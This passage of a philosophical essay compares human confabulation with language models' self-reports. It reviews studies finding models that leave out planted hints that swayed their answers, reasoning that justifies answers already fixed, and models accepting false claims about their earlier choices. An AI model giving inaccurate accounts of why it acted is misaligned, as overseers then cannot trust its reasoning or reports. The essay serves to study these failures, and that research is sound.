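Many supposed examples of people misjudging why they acted don't show that they did. In the 1950s, the writer Vance Packard reported that psychologists at an advertising agency had asked people why they didn't buy kippers. Most said they disliked the taste, but 40% of those people had never tasted one. Packard concluded that taste could not be their reason. Sandis points out that this doesn't follow, because people can act on beliefs that are false or that they have no right to hold. Someone convinced that kippers taste horrible may avoid them for that reason,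 and his explanation is then correct even if he is wrong about the taste.

### Why this pair of stockings?

In 1928, the publicist Edward Bernays wrote that a man may think he is buying a car for transport when he is really buying it because people in his group buy cars. Bernays then asked why the man was buying a car instead of a piano. Sandis objects that Bernays treats this as the same question as why the man was buying a car. An answer to "Why this rather than that?" is a contrastive explanation, which must cite something that makes a difference between the two options.

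The shopper in Michigan pointed to a pair of stockings because an interviewer had asked her which was best and she was willing to help. That explains why she chose a pair instead of walking past, but not why she chose the pair on the far right over the one on the far left, since either choice would have been just as helpful. Position may explain why she chose the pair on the right. These are explanations of different things, so finding that position mattered does not show that her reason played no part.

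People have no reason for doing most details of an action one way rather than another. A woman who walks to the shop for milk may have no reason for starting with her left foot, but she is still walking there intentionally. If every such detail needed a reason, nobody would ever act. The causal theory can allow for this because it treats an action as intentional under some descriptions and not others. The shopper who took the right-hand pair of stockings intentionally chose a pair, but she did not intentionally choose the pair on the right, just as Davidson's man who flipped the light switch did not intentionally warn the prowler.

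However, the shopper also answered the contrastive question by saying that this pair had the finer knit. Whether she was wrong about her reason, or only about the stockings, depends on how the pair's position influenced her.

A pair's position may have affected whether she believed it was better. If she compared the pairs in order, as Newell and Shanks suggest, she did choose the last one because she thought it was better. *Unconscious influences on decision making* compares her to somebody who views one apartment a day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last. It would be strange to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced that person's choice, even though it determined which apartment they saw last.

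Packard describes a test that fits this account rather well. Researchers gave housewives the same detergent in three different boxes. The women said the detergent in the yellow box was too strong, and many complained that the one in the blue box left clothes looking dirty. They liked the detergent in the third box, whose colours the researchers considered well balanced. Sandis thinks the box affected their preference by making them believe its contents washed better. If so, the women were right about why they preferred that detergent.

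Sandis also gives the example of Frank, who hires Arno instead of Maureen because he believes Arno types faster. Maureen types at least as fast, and Frank believes otherwise only because he is biased against women. His reason for hiring Arno is his belief about typing, and the bias explains why he has that belief. Sandis thinks this distinction matters in law, for example when a court has to decide whether someone acted for reasons of race. Maureen can fairly complain about the bias whether or not it was Frank's reason.

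In all these examples, something odd happens before the agent has a reason, whereas deviance concerns the link between the reason and the behaviour. Once the shopper believes that the last pair is the best, her belief leads her to point to it in the same way that a well-founded belief would.

Position could also have affected her choice directly. *Degraded conditions* (Antony, 2014), a commentary on Newell and Shanks, suggests that position would then be a mere physical cause. Even a shopper who knew she tended to choose things on the right would not see "it's on the right" as a reason for preferring those stockings. Her remark about the knit would be an afterthought.

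Sandis is confident that position and packaging influence choices by changing people's beliefs. The detergent test gives him some support, but the stocking study can't show whether he is right. Interviewers asked for reasons only after shoppers had chosen, so a shopper could have formed her belief about the knit after choosing.

Even if Antony's suggestion is correct, the shopper differs from the climber. Her belief about the knit caused nothing, so it did not cause her choice in a deviant way. Her willingness to answer the interviewer's question did cause her to choose a pair, and it did so in the ordinary way.

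One can often detect an idle reason by taking it away. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked participants about harmless violations of taboos, such as a case of incest that hurt nobody. Participants offered one reason after another for condemning it, and rarely changed their minds when the interviewer showed that a reason did not apply. Sandis agrees that their feelings, not these reasons, caused their judgements. The shopper's case would look similar if we convinced her that the knits were identical and she still insisted on the pair to the right.

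Antony also thinks that experiments with identical products are a poor test of how well people know their reasons. If there is no good reason to prefer one pair, any reason a shopper gives for preferring it will be wrong. She admits that a fair test would be difficult, since the researchers would need to know that somebody had a reason and what it was. Morris and colleagues later came fairly close to such a test, and their participants did much better than the shoppers, as we would expect if Antony is right.

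### Picking without a reason

The shoppers at least thought one pair was better, but sometimes people know they have no reason to prefer either option. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser discussed such cases in their 1977 paper *Picking and Choosing*. Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* quotes their definition, on which people choose when differences in their preferences determine what they take, and pick when they take something without such a preference.

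Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, gives the example of a bowl of candies that all seem identical to you. You may take one, and you would rather have one than none. People in this situation do take one, although Leibniz thought there could be no choice between "absolutely indifferent" things, since a choice must have some reason.

Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, explains how people choose when reasons don't settle the matter. Reasons may rule out some options but leave several open, and the agent then has to rely on a causal process that has nothing to do with reasons, for example by taking whichever candy is closest. A later version of this work, *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (Stone, 2014), treats picking as one of four ways to decide in such cases. Two of the others are using a random method, such as tossing a coin, and deferring to somebody else.

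Picking shows that an action can depend on a cause that isn't a reason and still be fully an action. If you take a candy from a bowl because you want one, you may have no reason to take that one rather than another. The correct answer to why you took that one is then that you had no particular reason. A person who says it looked the freshest may be confabulating, but he could have taken it in exactly the same way as someone who answers correctly.

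Libet's students were picking when they let the moment of each movement come by itself, and so is a manager choosing between two applicants she knows are equally good. Ullmann-Margalit stresses that the balance of reasons defines picking, however much is at stake, so picking can be consequential, as the manager's choice suggests.

Such a mistake need not be random either. Sandis imagines a variant of Frank's story in which Frank considers Arno and Maureen equally good and thinks he is choosing at random, but his bias makes him favour Arno. Frank still acts, but he is wrong about what settled his choice, and he would probably make the same mistake with the next two applicants.

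### Anscombe and knowing what one is doing

Causal theorists treat a false explanation as a mistake about an action, but for Anscombe it may mean that there was no such action. *Deviant Formal Causation* (Paul 2011) sets out Anscombe's view and how later philosophers have developed it. Anscombe holds that people who do something intentionally know what they are doing without observing themselves, so if a man says "I was not aware I was doing that", or knows it only because he saw himself do it, he was not doing it intentionally.

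We can also ask him why he is doing that, meaning what his aim is. He may answer that he is moving his arm to work a pump, and working the pump to fill a water tank. This understanding of what he is doing, and what for, is his practical knowledge. It unites his movements into the single action of filling the tank.

On this view, as Paul describes it, practical knowledge is the formal cause of the action. A formal cause makes something the kind of thing it is, whereas an efficient cause, the kind Davidson had in mind, brings an event about. Anscombe's followers can use this idea to avoid the problem of the climber. He discovered that he was letting go when his grip failed, so he did not know it without observation, and his movement never had the form of an intentional action.

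The man who phones his sister is a more serious difficulty for them. Asked why he is calling, he says he is worried about her health. He would deny that he is seeking a loan, so it is hard to see how he could be seeking one intentionally on Anscombe's view. A causal theorist can say that he is doing so intentionally without realising it. Many of Anscombe's followers now require only a belief about what one is doing, rather than knowledge, but he lacks the belief too.

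Most of the experiments do not reveal mistakes of this kind. The shopper knew that she was choosing a pair of stockings to answer a question. She didn't know why she had ended up with the last pair, but nobody suggests that she was aiming to choose from the right. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know what they are trying to achieve. Somebody who accepts a swapped photograph presumably also knew which face he was pointing to when he made his choice.

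When the split-brain patient stood up and said he needed to stretch, the half of his brain that spoke had apparently learned, much as an onlooker would, that he was standing. Anscombe could reasonably deny that the speaking half stood up intentionally. Libet's students are a harder case for her, because a few of their movements surprised them. If they did not know that they were moving until they felt it, she would have to say that those movements were not intentional, even though the students were doing what they had agreed to do. But the students reported only that they had noticed no urge beforehand, and people can know what they are doing without having noticed an urge to do it.

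### The two gardeners

Paul argues that Anscombe's followers also have a deviance problem, and illustrates it with an example adapted from Anscombe. Two gardeners are each pumping water into the tank of a house occupied by evil politicians. Both know that the water is poisoned and that the politicians will drink it. One gardener wants to kill them so that a better government can take over. The other only wants to earn his pay.

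The gardeners move in the same way, and both know without observation that they are poisoning the politicians. But only the murderous gardener aims to poison them. His indifferent colleague foresees the deaths as a side effect. If an action gets its form from the agent's knowledge of what he is doing, both gardeners seem to have poisoned the politicians intentionally.

Anscombe distinguishes the two men by how they answer the question "Why?". Paul replies that what they are ready to say can't make the difference by itself, because people often disown what they fully intended. Something must make the gardener's answer true. If we say the men reasoned differently, we still need to know what makes that true, since both decided to pump with the same facts in mind.

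Paul's solution is that an intention is a commitment to bringing something about, and that this commitment causes behaviour. If the politicians switched to bottled water, the murderous gardener would look for another way to poison them, whereas the indifferent one would go on filling the tank. Her account is a version of the causal theory, and she accepts that the theory still has no agreed solution to the problem of deviance, where an intention causes behaviour in the wrong way. "In the end, deviance plagues us all," she writes. She also leaves open whether Anscombe's followers could find a better answer.

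Her example also applies to confabulation. The murderous gardener might sincerely convince himself that he is only doing his job. If he then went out of his way to poison the bottled water, we would stop believing his explanation, but we would not doubt that he was acting. We would judge him by how his behaviour changed with the circumstances, not by his report.

### Wegner on the feeling of will

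Some psychologists and philosophers think that people misunderstand themselves much more generally. Their views would support the parity argument by showing that human failures are more than occasional lapses. But if these views also imply that people don't really act, they contradict one of the argument's premises.

Wegner argued that conscious will is an illusion, in the sense that the feeling of willing an action does not reveal what caused it. If you always knew when a certain branch was about to move in the wind, you might come to feel that you were moving it. Wegner thought we feel that we cause our own actions for much the same reason. A thought comes just before the action and fits it, and we notice no other cause.

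People sometimes do something without feeling that they are doing it. In the nineteenth century, groups of people sat with their hands on a table and waited for spirits to move it. The table often moved, and they were sure they weren't pushing it. Michael Faraday put devices between their hands and the table to measure the force, and found that they were pushing it.

*Mind's Best Trick* also describes how the surgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the exposed brains of conscious patients. The patients made complex movements that looked voluntary, but said Penfield had "pulled it out" of them. The paper concludes that the experience of will is added to voluntary action and does not cause it. In another experiment it describes, people chose which index finger to move after hearing a click, while magnetic pulses to the brain influenced the movement. People can fail to notice such a cause and still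 feel they are choosing as usual.

Penfield's patients are a weak example, because his electrode moved them and they were right to say that they had not done it. In the finger experiment, the pulses could explain why a participant moved the left finger rather than the right, but she moved a finger at all because she was following the instructions. The people around the table show that someone can do something without feeling that they are doing it. This makes the feeling an unreliable guide to what causes our behaviour, but it doesn't show that our intentions don't cause it.

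Wegner himself thought that unconscious mental processes cause our actions, and that these processes closely resemble our conscious thoughts. If they include desires and intentions, they satisfy the causal theory.

Conscious thoughts also seem to affect behaviour. In another commentary on *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Roy Baumeister and two colleagues describe their review of experiments that varied people's conscious thoughts and measured what people did. They found many effects on behaviour, though they doubt that consciousness produces any behaviour entirely on its own. Wegner could reply that the experiments also altered unconscious processes, which then produced both the thoughts and the behaviour. That possibility is difficult to rule out, but it would not show that people were insensitive to reasons.

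### Carruthers on interpreting oneself

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that we learn what we believe and want much as we learn what other people believe and want, by interpreting evidence. In a phrase that Sandis quotes, our access to our own attitudes is "interpretative rather than transparent". Part of his argument is that people who confabulate feel as if they are looking directly into their own minds. Since we can't tell from the inside whether we are confabulating, and interpretation could explain our reports either way, Carruthers sees no need to assume that we also have direct access. He also argues that people never consciously decide to act.

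However, two processes can feel the same and still be different. You may be equally sure that you locked the door whether you remember doing it or only imagined it. There is also an alternative to both introspection and interpretation. Sandis argues that people usually know their reasons because they are the ones who weigh the considerations and make up their minds. If you ask a woman why she is taking a job, she can think about the salary and the commute without examining her own mind. This seems right for a decision she is making now, but it is less convincing for one she made earlier, such as the choices the shoppers had to explain.

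Confabulation may even count against Carruthers. *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* (2018) argues that people confabulate because they want to meet an obligation to know and explain the reasons for their attitudes. The paper takes this as evidence that we have a distinctive kind of access to those reasons. That conclusion is debatable, since people can feel obliged to know something they have no special way of knowing.

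Who is right hardly matters for the question of action, though, because Carruthers's theory is about how we know our attitudes. Even if we know them only by interpretation, and often misinterpret them, they could still cause our behaviour in the right way.

### Chater on invented reasons

In *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain*, the psychologist Nick Chater goes further, arguing that there are no stable beliefs and desires inside us to find. When somebody asks why we did something, he says, we make up an answer on the spot. He relies on evidence from choice blindness and split-brain patients, and also concludes that it is misguided to demand perfectly transparent AI.

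The most direct evidence for the general claim comes from Johansson et al. (2006), *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, which compared people's explanations of real and swapped choices by counting words and measuring similarities in meaning, and found very few differences. Chater argues that if people were reporting their true reasons, their explanations of real choices should look quite different from their explanations of swapped ones.

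But an explanation invented after a choice doesn't show what caused it. Chater's view is also hard to reconcile with how accurately most participants described their own preferences to Morris and colleagues. Chater might answer that people remember their earlier choices and try to be consistent. But if someone has a lasting tendency to favour large homes, and it guides their choices, that is already much of what we mean by a preference.

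Even if Chater's view were true, it would be awkward for the parity argument. If people had no beliefs or desires, nothing could cause their behaviour in the way the causal theory requires, so the theory would imply that they do not act. On a milder reading, people form their attitudes when they need them. The causal theory is compatible with that, because a desire formed a second ago can cause an action just as well as one held for years.

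### What the four requirements are about

Of the four requirements for genuine action, only the sensitivity requirement is purely about causation. The report and recognition requirements concern what agents know about their behaviour. The initiation requirement combines the two, since a conscious intention must start the behaviour. A causal theorist can accept that an intention must start the behaviour but, like Mele, deny that the intention must be conscious.

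The bolder parity argument therefore fails, because the experiments do not show that people's reasons cause their behaviour in deviant ways. The original argument requires only that people sometimes act and misreport why, and they do. It shows that a critic cannot infer from a model's false explanation alone that the model's answer had the wrong kind of cause. To find out whether it did, we would have to change the model's supposed reasons and see what happens to the answer.

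A critic who follows Anscombe can narrow the report requirement so that an agent must know only what it is doing and for what purpose. The shopper met this narrower requirement even though she gave the wrong reason for choosing the last pair, so the human experiments give the critic little reason to drop it.

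## How do language models do on the same tests?

Researchers can change a model's supposed reasons much more easily than a person's. They can ask the same question a thousand times with one detail changed, give a model a preference that nobody has put into words, or alter its internal activity while it works out an answer. The evidence on models is therefore more exact in some respects than the evidence on people. But it goes out of date quickly, and most of the experiments so far used models that by late 2026 were small or well behind the best.

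### Hints that models leave out

The best-known early result comes from Miles Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 gave language models prompts with a hidden bias. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example was "A". The models chose "A" more often as a result but gave other reasons for choosing it, much as the manager cites experience after picking the name at the top. Those models are now obsolete, and their developers had not trained them to reason at length before answering.

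Most later studies add a hint to the question instead. In the version that *CRoS* (2026) describes, researchers take questions that a model answers correctly, add a hint that points to a wrong answer, and collect the cases in which the model switches to that answer. The score is the share of these cases in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint's influence. If the model switches in 40 cases and the chain of thought acknowledges the hint's influence in 30 of them, the score is 75%.

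The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models in earlier tests acknowledged planted hints in only a minority of cases. Newer open models acknowledge them more often, but it is hard to say how much more because the measured rate depends on the scoring method. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the rate was 69.7% when a language model judged the reasoning and 82.6% when a pipeline that relies partly on text patterns did. The two methods disagree most about hints that work by social pressure, which models also acknowledge less often than hints that involve breaking a rule.

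The result also depends on whether one reads a model's reasoning or only its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined both in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer. The hint was mentioned only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the final answers would therefore conclude that models usually conceal or overlook what influenced them, even though their reasoning usually mentions it. But the study counted keywords, and a model can mention that the user suggested "B" without saying that this is why it chose "B".

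These figures are a weak basis for comparing models with Maier's participants, because the models' hints were written into the question. The models may look better than his participants, most of whom never mentioned his hint.

An explanation that leaves out a hint is also hard to interpret. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model explains an answer in a separate computation after giving it. This second computation may not draw on whatever produced the answer, or it may draw on it without the explanation mentioning it, and a transcript looks the same in both cases.

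The newest models in these studies appear in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which tested six frontier models, including DeepSeek V4, on guessing the age of a text's author. The models explained their mistakes in 603 sessions and attributed them to the text or the set-up in only four. DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical. Of its 114 explanations, 68 used words like "stereotype", for example to describe treating enthusiasm for sport as a sign of adolescence. It also relied on such stereotypes the most. The study concludes that these explanations are plausible text and do not reveal how the model reached its judgement.

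That seems too quick. If DeepSeek V4 did stereotype, its explanation was correct. But we don't know whether it had any special knowledge of the cause, since anyone who saw the mistake could have guessed it.

### Preferences that nobody wrote down

A better test needs a cause that a model could not guess. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) created such causes by training preferences into OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Their team included Adam Morris, who led the human study of choices between homes and films.

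The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a flat. The options in each choice differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute was given a random weight between −100 and +100. Macbeth was therefore as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers then trained the models on 50 of each character's choices. The training data included the flats Macbeth picked but not his weights.

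Next, the models made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers used these to estimate how heavily the models weighed each attribute. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to state those weights. The models could not see their earlier choices, so they could not work out the weights from them.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights and the weights used in choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
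| Weights used and weights reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights used and reports by the original, untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights used and weights reported, after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The third row rules out the simple explanation that the models were only guessing what somebody like Macbeth would want. If they had been, the original versions should have guessed about equally well.

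For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The training also improved the models' reports about preferences that nobody had instilled, such as their own assumptions about which cereal Jean Valjean would buy. GPT-4o's correlation for these preferences rose from 0.46 to 0.71, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 0.40 to 0.70.

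In the human study, the average correlations were 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. Plunkett and colleagues say that trained models are about as accurate as people, but the two designs differ in several ways:

- People had just made 100 choices and could remember some of them, while the models had no access to theirs.
- Nobody gave people examples of correct self-reports. The models' higher scores came only after such training.
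- People described their own tastes. The models described preferences that they had learned to act on for a fictional character.
- The human figures average one correlation per person, while each model's figure covers 500 weights from 100 different kinds of choice.

Because the weights could be positive or negative, a model could get a high correlation by knowing only whether Macbeth liked or disliked each attribute, not how strongly. If it reported +1 for every like and −1 for every dislike, its reports would correlate with the random weights at about 0.87 (the average size of a weight, 50, divided by the standard deviation, 57.7). If it got only 81% of the directions right, the correlation would still be about 0.54. So the correlation alone does not show that GPT-4o knew how much each attribute mattered. In the human study, the direction was probably obvious for most attributes, since tenants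 generally prefer, for example, a better kitchen. People's scores must therefore have depended more on how well they knew the sizes of the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Training a model to prefer low ceilings may also have trained it to say that it prefers them, without the report depending on the preference.

### Learning to choose before learning to report

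The follow-up study, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), tested that possibility by training open models on the same kind of choices and measuring their reports during training. Early in training, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 already chose well, with a correlation of 0.82 between its choices and the random weights, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report anything.

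At the early stage, this model was much like the man who phones his sister for money and says he is worried about her health. Its preferences guided its choices fairly reliably, but it described those preferences incorrectly. If such preferences count as reasons, the model was acting on them well before it could report them. This is fairly direct evidence that a system can misreport its reasons while its choices still depend on them.

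Atkinson and colleagues also looked for what had changed inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. In models that reported their new preference badly, the preference affected choices most at layer 49 but reports most at layer 38. In models that reported it well, both effects peaked at layer 38. Models seem able to describe a preference only if training stores it early enough for the parts that produce descriptions to use it. A smaller version with 40 layers, which could not describe its preferences after ordinary training, did much better when training changed only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers.

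They then compared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. The overlap between the internal parts used for choices and those used for reports averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 would mean complete overlap. Even accurate reports therefore relied on many parts that the choices didn't use, but the difference suggests that they were accurate partly because they shared a cause with the choices.

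Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found something similar with a different kind of explanation. They trained the model Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if they removed a hint. All the correct answers used in training came from an earlier version of the model, whose behaviour differed slightly. Where the two versions disagreed about the effect of a hint, the trained model described its own current behaviour rather than the earlier version's 79% of the time. Artificially changing its internal activity also tended to shift its answers and explanations together. The effect disappeared when the researchers did nothing during training to keep the model's behaviour close to the earlier version's, so training a model to explain itself does not always produce it.

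### Would an outsider do as well?

Nisbett and Wilson thought that an accurate report shows self-knowledge only if an observer could not have matched it. Few studies of language models compare the model's reports with an observer's, and those that do use different kinds of observer.

The original, untrained models in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment had only general knowledge to go on, like the observers in the Nisbett and Bellows study. Morris and colleagues set a harder test by showing observers all of a participant's choices. Felix Binder and colleagues had run a similar test on models in 2024. They trained one model to predict how it would respond to a prompt, and a second model on the first one's behaviour. The first model still predicted its own responses better than the second did.

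The test by Binder and colleagues is probably the closest machine counterpart to the human observer comparison, but it concerns what a model will do, not why. They acknowledged that a model might succeed by privately working out its response and then describing it. Similarly, a person can imagine the menu and predict that she will order the fish, without knowing why she prefers it.

Models have done poorly in other comparisons. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2025 study by Song and colleagues, who asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared these judgements with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models predicted their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random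 their choice of words is, no better than they predicted that of other models.

Researchers have also trained models to describe internal activity in words, and found that models describe their own activity better than that of other models. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, don't find this convincing evidence of introspection, because any model works with its own internal format and would need some kind of translation to read another's. Their objection seems fair if the question is whether models have a special faculty of introspection, but it matters less for the report requirement, which a model could meet without such a faculty.

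There is some evidence that models have information about themselves that an outsider would miss, but it is patchier than the evidence for people, and much of it comes from models that were given special training.

### Planted concepts

In 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tried to test introspection more directly. Researchers can often find a pattern of internal activity that represents a concept, such as bread, and add it while a model is running. Lindsey told Claude models that he might inject a "thought" in this way and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. The conversation contained no clues to the answer. Even the best models succeeded only about 20% of the time, but they rarely claimed to detect a thought when none had been injected.

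In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of coherent responses, depending on the layer where they injected the concept, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Neither model reported an injection in the few dozen trials without one.

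When Qwen named the wrong concept, it named "apple" 75% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common mistake. If the models had faintly detected the concept, we would expect them to confuse related things, such as bread with cake or a trumpet with a violin. Their correct guesses also came later in the response than the wrong ones, and became much rarer at many layers when the researchers stopped injecting the concept before the model began to reply. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models can detect that something unusual has happened but can't identify what it is. When models do name the right concept, it is probably because the injection pushes any text they write towards that concept.

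They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain themselves. The two cases are partly alike, but a model that detects a planted concept has not made a choice it could explain.

The models may not be detecting injections as such. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, where this did not happen, it still claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald think some of the detection is real.

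Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they left the model's internal activity alone but gave it an odd prompt saying that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B often classified these trials as injected thoughts. When it could choose between an odd prompt, an injected thought and no interference, it did little better than chance. It may therefore be detecting that something is unusual without being able to tell whether the cause is the prompt or a change to its internal activity.

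Their paper also re-examines experiments in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own internal activity. A simple program given only the text, and so another outside observer, predicted the labels about as well as the models did.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports more favourable results. Models had to identify where in the text the researchers had interfered, with no clue in the visible text. The study concludes that models process information about their internal state and regulate how they express it before they answer. Identifying the position takes more than a vague sense that something is wrong. But a model could also locate a strange sentence in a text, so this result does not fully answer Singh and colleagues.

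These disputes are partly about what should count as introspection. One definition requires only that a report accurately describe the state that caused it. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* objects that a state could cause an accurate report by a deviant route. This is a version of the problem of Davidson's climber, and it seems no easier to solve for introspection than for action.

### Who notices a swapped answer?

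The recognition requirement is the only one for which a single study has tested both people and models on similar material. That study, *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), concerns the people AI companies pay to compare chatbot responses, whose judgements are used to train the companies' models. Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each 20 pairs of responses. After some choices, a new page showed the chosen response and asked the participant to justify the choice. Four times per participant, the page showed the rejected response instead.

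People objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant picked an answer explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

As with the faces, people who said nothing may still have noticed the swap. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the written justification said that this was not the response the person had chosen. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine people who had never objected described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Some justifications fitted the response the person had actually chosen, not the one on the page. Wu says that whether people noticed makes no difference to the companies, whose data are wrong either way. But it makes a large difference to the recognition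 requirement, and people failed to recognise at most 91% of the swaps.

People may also have had little to recognise. They agreed with the existing judgements of the same pairs only 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%, so many of their choices were probably close to arbitrary.

Wu then tested fifteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model chose between two responses and explained its choice. In the next message, Wu calmly congratulated the model on preferring the *other* response and asked what made that one better. Nine models accepted this false claim about their choice at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

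In a second version, the models first gave their choice without an explanation. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Acceptance also rose significantly in three other models and fell in one, while six models still caught nearly every false statement. Wu concludes that some models had only been checking the new message against their earlier explanation, while others could go back to the two responses.

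When a model accepts a statement about its earlier choice, the reason is as unclear as when a person stays silent. DeepSeek-R1 could have read its original choice, which was still in the conversation. It may have failed to check, or it may have gone along with the user, as most of the models did when a user openly pressed them to reconsider. It may also have answered the question of what made a response better without endorsing its premise.

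### Rereading and remembering

Wu's models did much better than his human participants, but they were doing something different. They were like an annotator who writes "A" on a form and forgets it overnight. If a colleague tells her the next day that she chose B, she can look at the form and correct him, which shows that she can read but not that she remembers choosing. If he had changed the form to "B" first, she could not tell.

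Like this annotator with her form intact, the models could still see their original answers. The human participants had only their memories, which the page in front of them contradicted. The comparison would be fairer if people could also see their original answer, or if the model's answer were removed from the conversation. But without its answer, a model could usually only judge the two responses again and infer which one it would have picked.

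Unlike the annotator, a model writing its second reply can still draw on intermediate results from processing the earlier text, including those that led to its choice. This might, in principle, let it recognise the choice as its own in a way that no other reader of the conversation could. Wu's experiment can't show whether any model does this.

There is also some reason to doubt that a model recognizes a choice as its own when it corrects a user about what it chose. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out that models spend most of their training predicting text that others wrote, in which "I" refers to somebody else. They have had little reason to learn to treat the text in front of them as their own. A model might therefore correct the user simply because the user's claim contradicts the conversation, just as it would correct a mistake about what a character in a novel had chosen.

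These results do not show whether Keshet is right. The nine successful models may have passed Wu's test just by reading carefully, and many people who were perfectly capable of recognising their own choices failed to object, as DeepSeek-R1 did.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

If a model's answer is already fixed before it writes any reasoning, the reasoning looks like a justification made up afterwards. Several groups have tested whether the answer is fixed that early by training a simple program, called a probe, to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity.

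Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five small models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. Their probes used the activity just before the first word of reasoning. The researchers scored the probes like the classifier in the slideshow experiment, by how often a probe ranked a "yes" case above a "no" case. The score was at least 98% for questions about anachronisms and acceptable behaviour, and between 81% and 96% for questions about sport. For logic problems, where writing out the reasoning helped the models most, it was between 69% and 88%.

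They also changed answers by pushing the internal activity towards "yes" or "no", and the written reasoning then sometimes included made-up facts that supported the new answer. One model had correctly answered a question about Lionel Messi, but after this change it stated that he was a basketball player and drew the wrong conclusion from that. This looks a lot like confabulation in split-brain patients. But when the researchers did the same to a model trained to reason at length, its answers seldom changed.

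Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Before a model began reasoning, their probes predicted whether it would use an available software tool or simply reply, with a score above 90%. Pushing the model's activity in one direction changed the decision in between 7% and 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. In one example, a user asks to hear the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. The model normally replies that it cannot play music, but after the push it reasons its way to turning the volume up to 100.

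In larger models, how early a probe can read off the final answer depends a good deal on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and the 120-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS on fairly easy questions, which mostly require remembering facts, and on graduate-level science questions. For easy questions, the probe could often read off the answer near the start, long before the reasoning gave any sign of it. For hard ones, the probe's accuracy began close to chance and improved gradually as the reasoning went on. The difference was clearer in DeepSeek-R1.

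### How far does this resemble Libet's experiment?

In both people and models, researchers find activity that predicts an outcome before the usual sign of a decision appears. The evidence from models is stronger in two ways. Brain scans predicted which hand someone would move only slightly better than chance, whereas the probes are often right about individual answers. Researchers can also change a model's early activity and see whether its answer changes, which Libet could not do with the readiness potential.

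But an early prediction may still reflect a leaning rather than a decision. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a smaller GPT-OSS model in a simple maze game that required fetching a key and unlocking a door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. The preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the model also announced a move in its reasoning, its preference had settled a median of 523 tokens (words or pieces of words) earlier. So this model did reach a decision before announcing it, but only after a good deal of reasoning.

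The reasoning also affected the outcome. When Okcu and colleagues replaced it with reasoning from a different decision, the model's move usually followed the replacement. Editing the model's internal activity during the reasoning had little effect. Cox and colleagues similarly found that deleting a model's reasoning seldom changed its answer, but misleading reasoning often did, so an answer present from the start can still change.

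Two differences from Libet's experiment matter more for the initiation requirement. Libet asked his students when they became aware of wanting to move. The first words of a chain of thought are not a report of awareness, and nobody knows whether anything in a model corresponds to a conscious intention. Whether the answer is found early or late, its timing therefore does not show whether a conscious intention came first.

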